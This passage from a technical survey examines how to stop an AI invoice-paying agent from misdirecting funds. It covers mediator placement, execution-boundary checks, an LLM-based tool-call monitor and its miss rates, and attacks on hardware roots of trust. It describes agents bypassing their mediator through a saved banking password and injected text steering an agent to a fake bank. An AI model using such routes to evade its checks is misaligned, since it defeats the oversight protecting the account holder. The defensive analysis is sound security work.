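Such a mediator still gets its data from a host it cannot trust. A dishonest host could give it last month's supplier list, from before the company removed a fraudulent supplier. Signing the list would not prevent this, because the old list also has a valid signature. The mediator would need to get the current version number from an outside source, such as the bank.

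| Where the mediator runs | Who can alter the check | What can go round it |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | Anyone who can run code in that process | Direct requests to the key; the web-banking password |
| In a separate service, with the key in the Enclave | An administrator or kernel-level attacker; the service's developer | The web-banking password; any other key the bank accepts |
| On the bank's server | The bank's staff; an intruder there; for the list, anyone who can add a payee | Payments from accounts at other banks |
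| In an attested trusted execution environment | Whoever approves new versions; someone who breaks the hardware | The web-banking password; any other key the bank accepts |

Hardware can make the mediator harder to alter, but even in the most elaborate of these arrangements, the agent can bypass the mediator by using the saved web-banking password. To prevent this, the company has to ask the bank to switch off web transfers and accept only orders signed with the mediator's key.

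### A correct check and a complete one

Wu and colleagues treat these as separate problems. They define an execution boundary as the last point at which a system can stop a proposed action before it affects the outside world. Their profile, EBL-Core, is a set of requirements for the check at that point.

In the paper's worked example, a treasury department authorises a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to one approved recipient. The agent must turn this into a single exact proposal, in this case to send that recipient 7,500 USDC, with the network and maximum fee already fixed.

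1. A program called the adjudicator compares the proposal with the authorisation and with two policies. The root policy sets a limit of 10,000 and requires evidence that the recipient is on an approved list and that the account holds enough money.
2. The operational policy can add restrictions but not remove any. Here it lowers the limit to 9,000 and requires evidence that enough people have approved. Missing, expired or contradictory evidence leads to a refusal.
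3. If the proposal passes, the system issues a grant, a single-use permission tied to the proposal's hash.
4. When the agent's side presents the grant, the system checks all the conditions again. It then marks the grant as used and makes the transfer in one indivisible step.

If someone changes the recipient after step 3, the hash changes and the grant no longer works. Because checking and acting happen in one indivisible step, an attacker can't swap account A for account B between them. The second check detects that the company removed the supplier at 10:00.

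Wu and colleagues tested these rules in a small Python program. All 34 test proposals and all 15 tests of how grants are handled gave the specified result. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. Everything ran in one program's memory and the transfer was simulated, so the tests show only that the rules are consistent enough to run. A real bank would have to ensure that each grant is used only once across several machines, which is harder.

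A company's system could pass all these tests and the company could still lose the money. The profile requires a valid grant for any use of the boundary, but it cannot require every way of moving the money to go through the boundary, because that depends on how the company has set up everything else. A correct check protects only the paths that pass through it. Complete mediation means that every path by which money can leave the account does so. Testing the check more thoroughly cannot establish this, because the saved password is elsewhere on the Mac and could be used without going through the check.

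Anyone who claims that a deployment is secure therefore has to state the six things Wu and colleagues list. The answers below are for the invoice agent when its mediator runs in a separate service on the Mac.

| What the deployment must state | An answer for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Which effects it protects | Transfers out of the company's account |
| Which components can produce those effects | The bank's payment system, on a signed order or a web-banking request |
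| Where the system checks grants | In the mediator, just before it requests a signature |
| Which components and keys it trusts | macOS, the mediator, the supplier list, the Secure Enclave, the payment key |
| Which other paths it has excluded | Copies of the old payment key, which the bank no longer accepts |
| Which failures remain outside the model | A takeover of macOS; a wrong account number in the supplier list |

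Comparing the second and fifth rows shows that this company has excluded the old key but not the web-banking password. The third row is also weaker than it looks. The bank checks for a signature, not a grant, so a program that can get a signature from the Enclave without asking the mediator can bypass the mediator.

The profile assumes the initial authorisation is correct. If someone has authorised a payment to account B by mistake, or because they believed a false invoice, EBL-Core guards that payment against any later change. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that hardware may strengthen a deployment, but their rules alone do not provide such protection.

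### Counting the paths

Son tried to compile the list of paths that Wu and colleagues ask for. *Governed MCP* puts the mediator in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system that Son wrote. The agents run in a sandbox and can reach the rest of the system only through functions that the kernel provides, so an agent can't edit or skip the check, as it could if the check were in a library.

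In the first version of the paper, Son claimed that the kernel checked all 123 paths. In the July 2026 version, Son withdraws that claim and reports a new count from a test program that runs inside the operating system.

| Kind of path | Total | Checked | Needs no check | Unchecked, but reaches a resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Tools offered through MCP | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
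| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths in the fourth column only read descriptive information or touch nothing that the kernel protects. The six in the last column are system calls with names such as `kv_set` and `send_msg`, which suggest storing data and passing messages. Sandboxed agents cannot make system calls, so the gap matters mainly for other programs on the machine. Son plans to close it in a later version.

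The share of paths checked, 43 of 59, is a poor measure of security. The kernel has no reason to check ten of the others, but a single unchecked path is enough to defeat the protection if it gives access to the money. For example, a message to another program with more authority could recreate the confused deputy problem. Son wrote the whole operating system and still had to withdraw the first count of paths. A company whose Mac runs software from dozens of vendors would find it much harder to list them.

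The new count covers only calls that a program makes openly, and Son excludes attacks on the kernel itself. When several programs run at once, the design also doesn't protect against a change to a tool's input between the check and the action. Wu and colleagues' indivisible step is meant to prevent such a change.

Anima OS does least well on the third of the 1972 requirements, that people can analyse the monitor. Its kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, and the most important of the six layers in the check is a language model with seven billion parameters, which nobody can analyse as they would a short program. The model estimates whether a tool call is dangerous. Son tested the check on 101 calls that he had labelled himself. It stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the model, the remaining rules stopped only 10 of the 37. When the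 model is 70 to 90% confident that a call is dangerous, the system by default lets the call through and logs a warning.

Son concludes that fixed rules without a model are not enough. That is plausible for his test, which ranged from reading files to deceiving other agents. But a payment order has only a few fields, and the company already knows the correct account number. A few lines of code can compare the two account numbers and would refuse account B every time, and a person can check that code completely. A language model might well classify the transfer as safe because it looks ordinary.

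### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a large service, Private Cloud Compute, that handles AI requests too large for an iPhone. The device checks the software on the server before trusting it. This reverses the roles in the payment example, because the customer's device is the relying party and the company's server has to provide the evidence.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an account by a researcher at a security company, describes the three mechanisms behind Apple's privacy claim. A node (one server in the system) keeps no user data after answering a request. Logs and performance data can leave the node only in fields that Apple has approved in advance. Before a phone sends anything, it checks that the node runs only software that Apple has published.

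The check works roughly like this.

1. Apple publishes each release of the node's software and records it in a public log.
2. A node starts up and produces signed evidence of the software it has loaded.
3. The phone compares this evidence with the log.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts its request so that only an approved node can read it. If they don't, it sends nothing.

The public log is there because Apple both runs the servers and signs their software. Otherwise, Apple could be forced to sign a special version that recorded one customer's requests, and the signature would be valid. Phones reject software that isn't in the log, so Apple would have to publish the special version before phones would accept it, and outside researchers could then find it. A bank could use the same method for a payment mediator, so that the developer could not secretly give one customer a version without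 the account check.

The original nodes are servers with Apple's own chips, each with a Secure Enclave. Apple certifies keys rooted in each node's Enclave, so an attacker can't copy the node's software to another machine and pose as the node. The Enclave also makes a new random encryption key for the node's data storage at every full restart and does not keep the old one, so nobody can read data left from before the restart. The Enclave does not run the AI model or inspect requests.

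According to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026), Apple's most capable cloud model now runs on Nvidia processors in Google's data centres, under an extension of the same protections. A phone that uses this model presumably has to rely on other companies' hardware as well as Apple's.

### A flaw in the published software

In July 2026, a Sentry researcher identified as Drinor described a serious flaw in Private Cloud Compute, CVE-2026-20685. The flaw was in `darwin-init`, the first ordinary program that runs when a node starts. It has full administrator rights and reads a configuration, downloads the packages that make up the rest of the system, unpacks and installs them, and starts the node's services.

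The mistake was that `darwin-init` didn't check the file names listed in an archive when it unpacked the files. It simply added each name to the path of the destination folder. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so if a file's name began with several pairs of dots, `darwin-init` would write the file outside the intended folder, with administrator rights. The standard unpacking library it used has protections against this, but `darwin-init` had not turned them on.

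Two other controls could have stopped the attack. One was a function for validating the package configuration, but it was empty in Apple's published source code. The other was a hash of each package. The hash was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out.

Drinor used the flaw to write files while a node was starting and to redirect its telemetry, including data about AI requests, to a server he controlled. This broke the rule that only approved fields leave a node. He worked in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which runs the real node software in a virtual machine, not on a server handling customers' requests. An attacker would also have to control the configuration that a node reads at start-up. A stranger on the internet would find that difficult, but someone inside the data centre's management systems might not. That possibility matters because Apple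 promises that even Apple cannot access the data.

The attack did not require breaking the hardware. Writing a file to the wrong folder doesn't extract a key from the Secure Enclave or make its boot ROM accept a false operating system. After a full restart, the Enclave's new storage key would make the planted files unreadable, but an attacker who still controlled the configuration could plant them again. Even with the keys intact, a customer's data would have left through software that was allowed to handle it.

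The phone would probably not have detected the tampering through attestation either. The vulnerable `darwin-init` was part of the software Apple had published, so a node running it would match the public log. The planted files were in the node's writable storage, not in the signed system software. An altered supplier list on a correctly attested payment server would go undetected for the same reason.

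Publication did help expose the flaw. Drinor could see the empty function in the source code and test the attack because Apple gives researchers the code and a way to run it. Few banks or agent developers offer both. Apple gave the flaw its CVE number, and Sentry reports a $150,000 award. Attestation becomes useful again once Apple replaces a faulty release, since phones can then refuse any node that still runs the old one.

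### Secure Exclaves

Apple's devices also have Secure Exclaves, a second kind of protected area that looks better suited to a mediator than the Secure Enclave does. Apple described them in a technical post on November 12, 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data*, says they are meant to process sound and images in the background without exposing either to the main operating system, the apps or Apple.

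Exclaves share the main processor with iOS or macOS but run under a separate operating system. The Secure Page Table Monitor, which has more authority than the main kernel, controls which memory each side can use. *Apple Exclaves* states that this protection is designed to hold even if an attacker takes over the main kernel. It adds that exclaves are active only on chips starting with the M4 and A18. ilsoftware.it's *Apple Secure Exclaves* states that exclaves can do much heavier work than the Secure Enclave, including running AI models, because they use the main processor's cores.

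The part most relevant to an agent's payments is a small program called the Exclave Indicator Controller. When an app requests the full picture from a camera, the controller releases the data only after confirming that the recording indicator is on and has been visible for long enough. On an iPhone 18 Pro, another exclave checks that the indicator's pixels are bright enough and that nothing next to them hides them.

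This is a reference monitor for camera and microphone data, because the data has no other way out and the main operating system cannot alter the check. Apple has also tried to meet the third requirement. It built exclaves on a small kernel from the same family as the Secure Enclave's, and it uses mathematical proofs to check that the kernel's code meets its specification. IT之家's *苹果详解 Secure Exclaves 安全架构* reports that, according to Apple, these proofs do not yet cover the whole kernel.

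A payment mediator could use the same design. One exclave would hold the supplier list and compare account numbers, and another would make sure the phone had displayed "4,800 euros to account A" before the key signed. Apple would have to extend the display check from a coloured dot to a line of text, but the result would come close to the trusted display that Breckenridge and colleagues ask Apple for.

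Outside developers apparently cannot build this. *Apple Exclaves* explains that Apple fixes the exclaves' resources when it builds the operating system, so a company could not add its own mediator afterwards. Pogorelec's list of uses from Apple's November 2026 post also includes only Apple's own, such as Siri and recognising people on its HomeView device.

Apple has a security reason to keep exclaves closed to outside developers, besides any commercial one. It audits every interface between an exclave and the main operating system to limit what can leak out, and it could hardly do that for thousands of developers. Apple could instead write just one exclave for confirming payments and let apps send it an order to display and sign, much as they now ask the Secure Enclave to use a key. Until Apple offers something like that, a company that wants a mediator its own Mac cannot alter has to run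 it on another machine.

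## How have hardware roots of trust been broken, and what did the attacker gain?

Moving the mediator to another machine helps only if that machine's hardware works as designed. Calif's exploit of the M5 Mac and the flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute got around hardware protection without breaking it, but other attacks have broken the hardware. Depending on the attack, the attacker gained the key, control of the software around the key, or the means to make any computer look like protected hardware.

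### Keys that were weak from the start

A key that never leaves its chip is still insecure if the chip generated it badly. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that a code library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak RSA keys. The flaw, known as ROCA, affected smart cards, Estonia's national identity cards and the TPMs in many brands of PC.

An RSA public key contains a number *N* = *p* × *q*, where *p* and *q* are secret primes. The key is safe only if nobody can work out *p* from *N*. To save time, Infineon's library chose only primes of the form

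*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is a fixed product of small primes. Only *k* and *a* vary, so an attacker has far fewer primes to consider than if the chip had chosen at random. The attacker needs no access to the device, only the public key. The researchers estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would take at most about $80 of rented computing, and a 2,048-bit key about $40,000.

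Firmware updates stopped the chips from making weak keys but could not strengthen existing ones, so owners had to create and register new keys. Estonia suspended the certificates of roughly 750,000 cards in November 2017.

An attacker who computes the key can backdate signatures, so an old signature from an affected chip is convincing only if an outside record shows that it existed before the attack became practical. Attestation would not have helped, because a certificate stating that the chip had generated the key would have been true. A key generated by ordinary software and then imported into the chip would have been safer in this case.

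### Keys that leaked during signing

The formula for elliptic-curve signatures lets anyone who learns the secret number *k* behind one signature calculate the private key *sk*. In 2019, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues disclosed TPM-FAIL, which affected a TPM chip from STMicroelectronics and a TPM that Intel implements in firmware. Both signed slightly faster when *k* began with zeros, so timing a signature revealed a little about *k*. An attacker could combine the timings of many signatures to find *sk*. A program on the same PC recovered a key from Intel's TPM in 4 to 20 minutes, depending on its privileges. In another test, the researchers recovered a server's key over a fast network in about five hours.

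Such a leak removes the main advantage of a non-exportable key. In the 56-hour compromise described earlier, malware that could use the chip's key but not copy it had access for 24 hours. With this flaw, the malware could extract the key on Monday morning and keep signing until the bank revoked the key a week later. Both makers issued fixes, but a cautious owner would also have replaced any key used before the fix.

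EUCLEAK, which Roche of the security company NinjaLab published in 2024, exploited a leak in the signing step that computes *k*⁻¹. It affected another Infineon library, used in YubiKey 5 security keys and other products. The attacker has to open the device, record its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes with equipment costing about $11,000, then analyse the recordings. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, fixed the problem in new devices but cannot update the firmware of those already sold.

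According to Roche, the flaw had existed for 14 years and gone unnoticed in about 80 high-level security certifications. The STMicroelectronics chip in TPM-FAIL was also certified, so a certificate is limited evidence that a chip doesn't leak.

### Flaws in Apple's start-up code

Apple's chips have one unchangeable start-up program for the main processor and another for the Secure Enclave. In September 2019, a researcher published checkm8, an unpatchable exploit for the main processor's program on chips from the A5 to the A11. Someone with the device in hand can use checkm8 over USB to run software that Apple hasn't signed.

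This does not by itself reveal the Enclave's keys. The Enclave still checks sepOS, unwraps keys and limits passcode guesses without relying on the main processor.

However, the attacker controls everything the main processor does, including which operating system starts, whether the mediator checks anything and which account number appears on the screen. Orders signed before the attack are as reliable as they were, but a signature made during it shows only that the Enclave had the key and that someone met the key's access rule.

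The flaw also affects Macs with the T2, a separate security chip in many Intel models, because the T2 is based on the A10. The T2 handles secure start-up, storage encryption and Touch ID (Apple, 2018), and it contains its own Secure Enclave. AppleInsider's *Apple's T2 chip has an unfixable vulnerability that could allow root access* reports that an attacker who uses checkm8 gains full control of the T2's main system. This doesn't decrypt files protected by FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, but the attacker can record the owner's password because the T2 also handles the keyboard. If the company's payment key accepts the Mac's password in place of a fingerprint, that password is enough to authorise a payment to account B.

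Moren (2020) reports that some security researchers thought the alarm was exaggerated. One of them, Will Strafach, confirmed that the T2 was vulnerable but pointed out that it had been vulnerable for some time.

The Enclave defends against this kind of attack by stopping with an error if it is asked to decrypt data while the device is in the recovery mode that checkm8 uses. In 2020, the Chinese research team Pangu presented Blackbird, a flaw in the Enclave's own start-up code on older chips. Combined with checkm8, it let an attacker get past that defence.

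Reports disagree on whether Blackbird affects the T2. The Eclectic Light Company's *How the Secure Enclave protects your Mac* (2023) says it does not. TechSpot's *Two iPhone jailbreaks can be used to hack the T2 security chip* says it does, and quotes the researcher Siguza: "checkm8 + blackbird and the T2 SEP is all yours" (the SEP is the Secure Enclave's processor). TechSpot's account is more convincing because it draws on people who worked on the exploits.

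An attacker who runs code inside the Enclave still cannot read the chip's unique ID, but can presumably make the hardware use that ID to unwrap stored keys. The attacker could also try passcodes without the limit on attempts, and would find any six-digit passcode within the 22 hours calculated earlier. Once a stored key has leaked, earlier signatures made with it are as doubtful as those from a ROCA key.

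Later designs address parts of the problem. Apple designed the Boot Monitor for flaws of this kind. The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of the Secure Enclave* (2025) reports that the first Apple silicon Macs gained protection against replay attacks. On a T2 Mac, a disk key saved before the owner turned on FileVault might still have worked afterwards.

### usbliter8

In June 2026, the research company Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit for the main processor's start-up code on Apple's A12 and A13 chips. These chips are in iPhones from the XR to the 11 Pro and in the second-generation SE. The exploit also works on two Apple Watch chips. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker needs physical access to the device, which must be in recovery mode and connected by cable to a small circuit board. The exploit then takes less than two seconds.

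The USB controller in these Apple chips comes from another company and has a flaw that lets it write incoming data outside the memory set aside for it. Apple's start-up code should have confined the controller to a safe region, but it left that protection switched off. The protection appears to be switched on in the A14 and later chips.

No software update can fix the affected chips. *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that moving to newer hardware is the most effective remedy. The flaw mainly endangers devices that are stolen, seized or left unattended.

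Within a month, the forensic software company Elcomsoft had improved the exploit and released a version for the A12 that can read and write memory and turn off the start-up signature check. Elcomsoft says in *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) that it wants to use this version to extract data from phones.

Neither Paradigm Shift nor Elcomsoft reports breaking into the Secure Enclave, but Paradigm Shift warns that control of the start-up code may open new routes to it. Suppose the employee approves payments with Countersign on an iPhone 11, and somebody borrows the phone for ten minutes. The intruder can start an altered iOS, but the Enclave may not unlock the employee's data, as happens after checkm8 on devices without the Blackbird flaw. A false lock screen could still record the passcode. If the intruder gets past that restriction, the phone could show account A while its key signs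 for account B.

### Attacks on server memory

A company that runs its mediator on a rented server relies on other hardware. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others, so that the server's owner cannot read it. Intel SGX does the same for part of a program.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, trace the weakness of these systems to a change of scale. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers could protect 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up checks against altered and replayed data. It also adopted deterministic encryption, in which the stored value *c* depends only on the key *K*, the address *a* and the data *d*:

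*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *d*)

Writing the same data twice to the same address produces the same encrypted value. An attacker who can watch the memory can therefore build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them later without knowing the encryption key *K*. While a protected program is signing, the order in which known values appear can reveal the secret nonce *k*, which lets the attacker compute the private key.

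Chuang and colleagues watched the memory using an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between a memory module and its socket. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system.

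The table's WireTap figures come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, its Battering RAM figures from The Hacker News (2025), and its DDRop figures from The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

| Attack | Disclosed | Cost | How it works | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000, and under 45 minutes | Reads traffic to older DDR4 memory | A key that signs false SGX evidence |
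| Battering RAM | September 2025 | About $50 | Redirects access to DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, and false attestation |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Reads traffic to current DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys from a fully updated machine, and signing keys from an AMD one |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Under $200 | Blocks writes to DDR5 memory | Control of TDX virtual machines, and a false start-up measurement |

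DDRop exploits the lack of replay protection. When the interposer blocks a write, the old encrypted value stays in memory and still decrypts correctly, so the processor treats it as current. The replay protection in Apple's Secure Enclave would detect the old value. But the Enclave only has to protect a small region of memory, and designers have yet to extend such checks to a terabyte of memory with acceptable overhead.

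With DDRop, the researchers switched a protected machine into debug mode, copied its memory and then restored the original data, leaving no sign of tampering. They demonstrated this attack, and read a victim's memory, only in TDX's default mode. They also overwrote the measurement that a virtual machine uses to prove how it started. An attacker could overwrite that measurement to pass off a mediator without the account check as the approved one.

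SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch for DDRop is possible, though the attack affects AMD's system less. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change the encryption in existing processors.

Intel and AMD reply that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel points to a 2021 publication that described the limits of its memory encryption. Customers can fairly be expected to read a specification, but many buy these systems to avoid trusting the server's operator, who has physical access to the machine.

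### Software attacks on AMD servers

Several attacks from 2026 need no interposer. They need control of the server's software, which is exactly what SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand.

*Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, April 2026) attacks the network inside AMD's processors that carries data between the cores and memory. AMD lets the motherboard's firmware, which it treats as untrusted, configure part of this network. Malicious firmware can leave the settings open to change and then discard writes from AMD's security processor. The security processor reports success even though the table that records who owns each page of memory was never properly set up.

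The Fabricked attack on AMD's Infinity Fabric lets an attacker read the protected machine's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack works every time. AMD could fix this flaw, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists new firmware from November and December 2025, along with the lowest version number that a verifier should accept.

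In September, part of the same research effort produced another attack on the same internal network. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes redirecting the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but the memory protections remain unset, and the attacker can again forge reports.

StackWarp, from January 2026, disturbs a protected machine's calculations. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), it can recover a 2,048-bit RSA key from a single faulty signature. Programs commonly speed up RSA by calculating a signature in two halves, one for each secret prime. If only the half for *q* goes wrong, the faulty signature *s*′ satisfies

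*p* = gcd(*s*′^*e* − *h*, *N*)

where *h* is the padded hash that the program signed, *e* and *N* are public, and gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly. AMD had released processor updates for most affected products in 2025. They prevent further attacks but don't protect a key that someone has already extracted.

### A secret that defeats version checks

A verifier normally deals with flawed firmware by refusing old versions. AMD's design supports this with a chain of hashes. If *s*₂₅₅ is a root secret in the chip and *v* is the firmware's version number, the chip derives the attestation key from

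*s*ᵥ = *H*^(255 − *v*)(*s*₂₅₅)

where the exponent means repeating the hash that many times. Firmware version 3 can calculate the secret for version 2 by hashing once more, but cannot go backwards to version 4. Even if an attacker breaks version 3, reports that claim to come from version 4 should still be reliable.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. They first used a flaw from 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. Later updates don't prevent this, because the chip's start-up code will still load the old, flawed firmware. They then exploited the fact that AMD had protected the fuses storing the secret against reading but not against further writing.

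With the root secret, an attacker can calculate *s*ᵥ for every version and sign a report that claims the newest firmware. Shen and Qin did all this through software, with administrator control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware.

AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on the earlier flaw. But the hash chain's purpose is to keep new versions trustworthy after an attacker has broken an old one. A verifier cannot solve the problem by requiring a higher version number, since the attacker can forge any number.

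### Why an attestation key matters more than a payment key

An attacker who extracts the company's payment key can sign payments from its account, but the bank can stop this by revoking that one key. With an attestation key, the attacker can falsely certify any number of new keys as protected by genuine hardware.

The Intel key that Chuang and colleagues extracted let them sign false attestation reports on any computer, even with no protection running. They also presented an attestation from someone else's Nvidia processor as their own, and ran AI workloads unprotected while the checks passed.

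Manufacturers used to install Android attestation keys at the factory. To prevent tracking, Google's rules let a batch of phones, usually at least 100,000, share one key. Some of these keys leaked, and people shared them online. With a leaked key, ordinary software on a modified phone could sign a certificate stating that the phone was unmodified and its keys were in hardware. The signature was genuine, so the certificate led back to Google's root.

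Google publishes a list of revoked attestation certificates, which servers have to check themselves. Revoking a key shared by a batch of phones blocks forgers, but it also makes every honest owner's phone in that batch fail attestation. A bank that has already enrolled customers under the key can't tell from the certificates which customers had protected hardware. Newer Android phones instead obtain short-lived certificates over the internet for their own keys, so Google can revoke one phone without affecting the others.

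A forged attestation is not enough to move a company's money. The bank has already registered the company's payment key, so the attacker would also have to get a new key registered in the company's name. The forgery is more useful to an account holder who wants to mislead the bank about how the account is protected. The company itself could claim that its key was in hardware and that the approved mediator had checked each order, when neither was true.

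Attestation can also mislead customers when nobody has stolen a key from the machine they meant to reach. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research by Muhammad Usama Sardar on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. Sardar's team tested seven ways of combining the two. None prevented a diversion attack, in which the customer checks a legitimate server but ends up encrypting data for a compromised one. The compromised server can be anywhere, so a single one could endanger customers of many uncompromised ones. Affected products included the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI.

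### The vendor as a point of failure

All of this hardware depends on a company that signs its software, updates it and vouches for its keys. That company can lose a key, make a mistake or receive a court order.

In 2022, a Google engineer reported that attackers had used leaked platform keys from several Android manufacturers to sign malware. Tweakers' *Platformcertificaten van meerdere Android-fabrikanten zijn gebruikt voor malware* names Samsung, LG and MediaTek among the affected companies. Platform keys, which are different from attestation keys, identify an app as part of the manufacturer's system, so malware signed with one could obtain system permissions without asking the user. Some manufacturers had also signed ordinary apps with these keys, and Android could accept a malicious version of such an app as a normal update. The manufacturers had to replace the keys.

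Updates can fail without an attacker. In 2021, a fault in the T2's firmware left some Macs unable to start after their owners installed a new version of macOS. Apple fixed the fault, but a company whose only payment key was on such a Mac would have been unable to sign anything new with it in the meantime, though its old signatures would still have been valid.

The best-documented case of legal pressure is the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI. The FBI had an iPhone 5c that belonged to the employer of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. On February 16, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to create a version of iOS for the phone that would not erase data or add delays after wrong passcodes, and would let the FBI enter guesses electronically. At 80 milliseconds per guess, trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 13 minutes.

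The FBI needed Apple's help because the phone would run only software signed by Apple. The government said it wanted access to one phone. Apple refused to write software to open it, arguing that the same software could open other phones and that the court had no authority to make the company write it. On March 28, the government withdrew its request because an outside party had helped it open the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force Apple to sign such software.

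The iPhone 5c had no Secure Enclave. The same order would be harder to carry out on newer devices, because the Enclave limits passcode guesses and, on chips with a Boot Monitor, a special sepOS would get different keys from the normal one. But Apple controls the root certificate for App Attest. If a court ordered Apple to certify a key that was not in any device, the bank would see a valid certificate. A public log of certificates, like the one Apple keeps for Private Cloud Compute's software, could help outsiders detect this, but only if verifiers rejected certificates missing from the log.

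Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) state the general assumption in *Double Blind Evals* that the protection holds as long as the hardware's maker and the company that runs the computer don't collude against the user, and the chip's secrets stay secret.

### Who has physical access?

Most of these attacks require physical access to the device, which is a common reason to discount them. That reasoning holds for the office in the example, because an attacker who sends a false invoice from another country cannot insert a circuit board into a server or attach a cable to the employee's phone. Sending another invoice is also much cheaper. But other people may routinely have the physical access that an attack needs.

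| What the attack needs | Attacks | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public key | ROCA | Anyone who checks the signatures |
| Many timed signatures | TPM-FAIL | A program on the same machine, or sometimes a computer on the same network |
| Control of the server's software or firmware | StackWarp, Fabricked, Mior, Shen and Qin's attack | The server's operator, or an intruder with the same control |
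| The device in hand | checkm8, Blackbird, usbliter8, EUCLEAK | The owner, a thief, the police |
| An open server and control of its software | WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail, DDRop | The server's operator |

In the table, the attacker is more often the operator than a thief. A company that wants to deceive the bank about its mediator has the machine on its premises and can take as long as it likes to attack it. An interposer that costs under $1,000 is expensive for stealing one payment of 4,800 euros, but cheap for falsifying years of records.

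Cloud providers have better physical security than most offices, and a large provider would risk its business by attacking customers, but individual employees may have other motives. KU Leuven (2025), the university where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to a server, and says Battering RAM leaves no trace.

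The reply is weakest where anyone can contribute a server. Some blockchain networks accept any machine with valid attestation, wherever it is. WireTap describes using a forged attestation report to join the test network of one of them, Secret Network, and obtain the secret that the network's encryption depends on. The paper recommends that such networks stop admitting arbitrary operators.

Tests of AI models can have the same problem. Trask and colleagues wanted to evaluate a Google model without showing Google the test questions or giving the testers access to the model. They ran the evaluation in Google's cloud, on a server protected by Intel TDX and an Nvidia processor. A Google service signed and checked the attestation report, which the researchers acknowledge increases the trust placed in Google. Nothing suggests that Google interfered, but it had physical custody of the server, and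 both TEE.fail and DDRop work against TDX.

Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some networks are adopting: verifying that a server is in a secure data centre, and accepting only particular processors known to be in one. Both exclude hobbyists who could physically tamper with a server, but the customer has to trust the people who run the data centre.

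## How should assurance levels be stated, and what happens when a device falls short?

An assurance level is a short label for how strongly a key or an environment is protected. A bank needs a label that it can write into a rule because it can't investigate the chip, the firmware and the data-centre staff behind every payment order.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, the November 2026 design described earlier, numbers its four grades of protection from 0 to 3. Level 0 is for keys in ordinary software, level 1 for keys in an operating system's keystore, level 2 for keys in dedicated hardware, and level 3 for a trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code. A cloud program also gets level 1 if its provider is the only one vouching for it.

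A verifier converts each manufacturer's evidence into one of these assurance levels. A service can then set a rule such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval" without interpreting TPM quotes or Apple certificates itself.

The authenticator is a background program, separate from the agent, that holds a different key for each service. The program that launches the agent also controls the agent's network connections and tells the authenticator which service the agent is actually connected to. If injected text sends the agent to a fake bank site, the authenticator has no key for that address, so it signs nothing.

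A person sets the agent's limits by signing a mandate. For the invoice agent, the mandate might allow a specific key, held in hardware of at least level 2, to pay suppliers through a specific bank until 31 December, and require fresh approval for any payment over 1,000 euros. The person signs with a passkey, a key pair that a phone or computer uses in place of a password at one website. A passkey normally signs a random challenge from the site. Ganesan replaces the challenge with the mandate's hash, so people can use the phones and security keys they already have.

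A payment then works as follows.

1. The authenticator checks that the mandate covers the bank and the action, has not expired, and that the device still meets the minimum level.
2. If the payment needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's device. The person's passkey signs a hash of this payment's data, so nobody can reuse the approval for another payment.
3. The agent's key signs the bank's address and challenge, the mandate's hash, the level, a counter and the action.
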